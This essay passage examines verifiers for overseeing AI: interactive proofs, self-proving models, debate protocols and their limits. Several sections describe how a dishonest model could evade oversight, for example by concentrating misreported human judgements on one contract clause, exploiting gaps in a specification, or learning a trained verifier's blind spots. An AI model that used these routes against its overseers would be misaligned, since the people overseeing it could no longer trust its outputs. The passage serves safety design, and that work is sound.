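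### Premise 4: strength has a dial

AI oversight has several settings that resemble key length. A developer can raise the score an output needs for approval, run more checks, or send more outputs to human reviewers, all without a redesign.

Raising the required score also rejects more good outputs. In an invented example, a verifier's scores for good and bad outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the average good output scores two standard deviations higher than the average bad one.

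| Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 86% |

In the last row, the verifier misses one-fiftieth as many bad outputs as in the first, a gain of less than 6 bits, but it rejects almost everything. A longer AES key has no such drawback, since the intended recipient can still read every message. To do better, the developer has to separate the two curves, which requires a better verifier rather than just a different setting.

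Increasing human review has a different limit. Reviewing every output instead of a tenth of them takes ten times as much work, and reviewers can still miss what they don't understand. A developer can also keep patching the overseer as testers discover new attacks, as Vassilev recommends, but every patch changes the design, which then needs new tests.

The interactive proofs described below do have an adjustable security parameter, because the verifier makes fresh random choices that keep each check independent of the last.

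### Premise 5: a different kind of replacement is ready

Cryptographers have SLH-DSA in reserve in case ML-DSA fails. A newer learned verifier is a weaker backup, since capable models tend to make the same mistakes. A formal proof checker would fail in different ways, but it can replace a failed overseer only on tasks that someone can state formally.

A developer can also replace the attacker, which a cipher user can't do. If an overseer fails against a new model, the company can return to an older model whose faults the overseer still catches. It can also take away the new model's access to important systems. Vassilev expects some attacks to succeed, so his advice includes limiting the damage and recovering quickly. These fallbacks are available now and don't require finding a verifier with different blind spots. They make the AI less useful, so a developer has to design its products to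 keep working with the weaker model.

### Soundness instead of a margin

A sound checker needs no allowance for the capability gap, because its error bound holds whatever the other side can do. Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff founded the theory of interactive proofs in the 1980s, which explains how a weak verifier can get this guarantee when checking a much stronger prover it doesn't trust.

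*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a verifier, Arthur, and an all-powerful prover, Merlin. Merlin claims that two graphs have different structures. Each graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, and the claim means that no relabelling of the dots would turn one graph into the other. With 20 dots there are more than two quintillion relabellings, too many for Arthur to try by hand.

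Arthur secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels, and asks Merlin which graph he started from. If the graphs differ in structure, Merlin can always tell. If they have the same structure, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal Arthur's choice, so Merlin can only guess. A false claim that they differ passes one round with probability 1/2, 20 rounds with probability about one in a million, and 128 rounds with probability 2^−128.

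Arthur can halve the chance of error by doing one more shuffle, so the protocol has both the asymmetry and the adjustable security parameter that learned verifiers lack. However intelligent Merlin is, he can only guess, because what he receives doesn't contain the information he needs.

### Proof checkers and models that prove their answers

A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, applies the same idea without interaction. The author writes the proof in a language with exact rules, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The check is the same whether a student or a superhuman model wrote the proof. *iSMC* (2026) applies interactive proofs to model checkers, which examine a system's possible states for violations of a stated requirement. The model checker proves its answers to a separate verifier, so the user doesn't have to trust the complicated program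 that found them.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove to a short, hand-written program that the answer was correct.

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3. The program can confirm that 6 divides both inputs and that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The model cannot get a wrong answer accepted, even with complete information about how the program works and unlimited computing power, because no valid proof of a wrong answer exists.

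Amit and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Even the best model failed to prove its answer for 2.6% of the pairs it answered correctly. The program rejects those correct answers, so the model's shortcomings make it less useful but never cause the program to accept a wrong answer.

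Rewarding the model for accepted proofs is safe for the same reason. Unlike a reward model, a sound verifier doesn't accept wrong answers that the model could learn to produce. The main drawback is that someone has to write a verifier for each task, and Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each one.

### Debates that need few human judgements

Interactive proofs can cover far more than divisors and graphs. In principle, a fast verifier can check any computation that needs a reasonable amount of memory, even one that would take far too long to run. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this result fails for computations that consult a black box. Human judgement is a black box because people can say whether a contract clause is fair, but nobody can write down the function that produces their answers.

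Their solution is to add a second prover. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that two provers were originally used so that a verifier could check them against each other, as police do with suspects. In a debate, the provers compete. Roughly, one model sets out its argument in steps, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument. A dishonest model can't raise the error rate above the bound even with unlimited computing, and its honest opponent needs only a feasible amount. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result lowers the error further.

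This protocol requires a complete argument that people could check step by step. Writing one out for a large program would be slow, so other protocols let the debaters break a claim into parts and expand only the disputed ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a weakness of those protocols with prime numbers. A dishonest debater takes the product of two huge primes and claims that it is prime. It divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to find that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false. To show which one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is as hard as breaking an RSA key.

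In the new protocol, the honest debater only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If one claim in 100 is false and nobody can tell which, it gives each a 1% chance of being false. The dishonest debater wins points by showing that an estimate is wrong in a particular direction, which it can't do reliably if it can't locate the false claim either.

The honest side needs computing comparable to its opponent's, multiplied by a factor that grows as 1/η², where η is the slack in the guarantee. Reducing η by a factor of a million can therefore take a trillion times as much computing, while Arthur achieves the same reduction with 20 more shuffles. The guarantee also applies only on average over a set of questions, so the dishonest side could still usually win on a particular question.

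The protocol works only for arguments that still hold when their parts contain small errors. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If up to a sixth of all the studies turned out to be flawed, the majority verdict would still stand. The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are correct, which again makes it less useful but not less safe.

Debate also depends on one side being honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They return to a single prover and let the verifier consult human judgement directly. Other researchers had proved that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation, so Chen, Kalai and Xi restrict theirs to computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change.

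Suppose an argument uses 10,000 judgements and its conclusion can survive errors in 1% of them. To support a false conclusion, the prover has to misreport more than 100. About 460 random checks would catch at least one false report with 99% probability, and about 1,400 would reduce the chance of missing them all to one in a million. Every 69 further checks halve that chance, however capable the prover is. The rest of the protocol makes the prover show that it combined the judgements correctly.

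The restriction excludes some of the most worrying faults. A single backdoor can make a program dangerous, and one bad clause can ruin a contract, so a verdict that every part is sound may depend on one judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover can misreport all the judgements about a single clause. In a long contract, these may make up far less than 1% of all judgements, so random checks would probably miss them.

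### What a proof leaves exposed

A proof establishes only what its specification states. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will correctly accept a proof that it does. A more capable model is better at finding such gaps, so its capability still matters even though it can't deceive the checker. This is a practical concern, since AI models exploited gaps in the specifications of cryptographic schemes in 2026.

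Experts can get definitions wrong too. The main theorem in an earlier version of the prover-estimator paper failed because of how it defined an argument's ability to survive small errors. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake.

The checker's code can also contain mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes a Lean-checked version of one of its main theorems, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses Isabelle to verify a basic building block of interactive proofs. A user still has to trust Lean or Isabelle, the program that carries out the protocol, and the computer that runs it. The verifier's random choices must also stay secret until they are needed, because a Merlin who could see Arthur's coin would win every round.

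Some efficient protocols still need an ordinary security margin. Two of the four that Chen and colleagues present are sound only against provers with limited computing power, because they rely on cryptographic tools such as hash functions. A model that could break the hash function could prove false claims. Developers would have to choose a security level for these tools that accounts for future attackers, including the overseen model, but they can use cryptographers' existing methods for this part of the system.

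Human verifiers also weaken the guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, but human reviewers make mistakes. If Arthur sometimes misreads Merlin's answer, his error rate can exceed the protocol's bound.

Many tasks have no formal statement. Carlini asked in his talk how anyone would write a mathematical function that detects every set of instructions for building a bomb. Judging whether a research plan is safe raises the same difficulty. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) try to extend interactive proofs to such tasks by training the verifier as well as the prover. A trained verifier can judge claims that nobody knows how to formalise, but it may have blind spots that the prover can learn to exploit. Developers would therefore again have to measure its miss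 rate and allow for more capable models.
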